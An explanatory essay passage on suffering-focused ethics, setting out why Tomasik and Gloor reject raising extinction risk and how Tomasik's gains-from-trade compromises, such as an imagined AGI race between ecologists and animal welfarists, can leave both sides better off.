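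The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows whether preventing pandemics raises or lowers s-risk overall. If the rule forbade any measure with even a slight chance of raising s-risk, it would forbid almost everything, including much of the work on s-risks. If only the expected effect counts, people need forecasts they don't have. The rule is more useful for choosing between ways to prevent extinction. It would favour disease monitoring that rival countries run together over bunkers that help only a few people survive.

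### Why Tomasik and Gloor reject raising extinction risk

A person who wants to reduce suffering might decide that preventing pandemics is not the best use of their time. That is very different from trying to make extinction more likely, which Tomasik and Gloor both reject. In the 2015 note on his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik urged people who care mainly about suffering to focus on more clearly beneficial projects, such as research on how to reduce wild animal suffering.

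Most people want to live and want their families and communities to continue, so extinction would violate some of their deepest interests. Gloor thinks morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as care for those who suffer. Even if care alone were a reason to prefer an empty universe, respect would be a strong reason not to bring one about.

Moral uncertainty is another reason to make AI safer rather than raise extinction risk. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters to create happy lives, so someone who finds a downside-focused view convincing could be wrong, and extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Gloor mentions the "moral parliament", an imagined body in which each moral view has influence in proportion to how likely it is to be right. Delegates for views that value survival would strongly oppose a plan to raise extinction risk, but nearly all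 of them could support safer AI.

There are also better ways to prevent suffering. Suppose a future is wonderful for almost everyone, but one group suffers terribly because of a particular problem. Preventing that future would remove the happiness along with the suffering, while solving the problem would remove only the suffering. Gloor notes that almost every value system favours solving the problem. His examples of widely acceptable work include AI policy, AI safety that pays attention to the worst outcomes, and international cooperation.

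People who focus on suffering also benefit from cooperation, because there are few of them and they need other people to adopt the safeguards they propose. Governments and AI companies would be unlikely to work with anyone who seemed to threaten their survival.

### How a compromise can leave both sides better off

Cooperation can make sense even for someone who cares nothing about the other side's goals. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two groups racing to build the first AGI, with the winner gaining control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. Each group has a 50% chance of winning.

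| Outcome | Value to the ecologists | Value to the welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists win | 100 | 0 |
| Welfarists win | 0 | 100 |
| Race, on average | 50 | 50 |
| Compromise | 60 | 60 |

The compromise works because the ecologists care about some animals more than others. They might want to keep large animals and a wide variety of species but not mind fewer insects. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. They might also add lifelike robot animals that don't suffer when predators eat them. If each side values this arrangement at 60, both do better than they could expect from the race.

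Not everyone would accept such a deal. Tomasik describes someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the available matter, a 50% chance of getting it all is worth 0.5M² to this person, while half of it for certain is worth only (M/2)², or 0.25M², so they would rather gamble. Overconfidence can also prevent an agreement. If each side in the race thought it had a 65% chance of winning, each would expect 65 from the race and refuse the 60.

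Some people consider certain values sacred and become even less willing to compromise on them when someone offers them money. They may be more willing if the other side offers a concession on something else they hold sacred.

Tomasik applies the same reasoning to human space settlement. He has serious reservations, but he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much. In return, he hopes they will consider safeguards against suffering.

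A similar trade could prevent wasted lobbying. Suppose supporters of space settlement planned to spend $10 million on lobbying and opponents planned to spend $8 million. If each dollar had the same effect, each side could hold back $8 million and leave the supporters' $2 million advantage unchanged. They could then spend the combined $16 million on safeguards that both wanted. Toby Ord proposed much the same thing in 2008 for charities on opposite sides of the debates over gun control and abortion.

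Tomasik admits that these bargains depend on power, not fairness. A small movement can't demand much, so he would avoid settling for too little when concern for wild animals might still grow. Waiting is also risky, and he gives the example of Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Animals and future digital minds cannot bargain, so they depend on people to do it for them.

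Distance would make bargaining much slower. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is about 110 million light-years across. If its civilisations held a congress at the centre, messages from the most distant members would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to get back. People who want safeguards on space settlement would therefore do best to negotiate them before the first ships leave.
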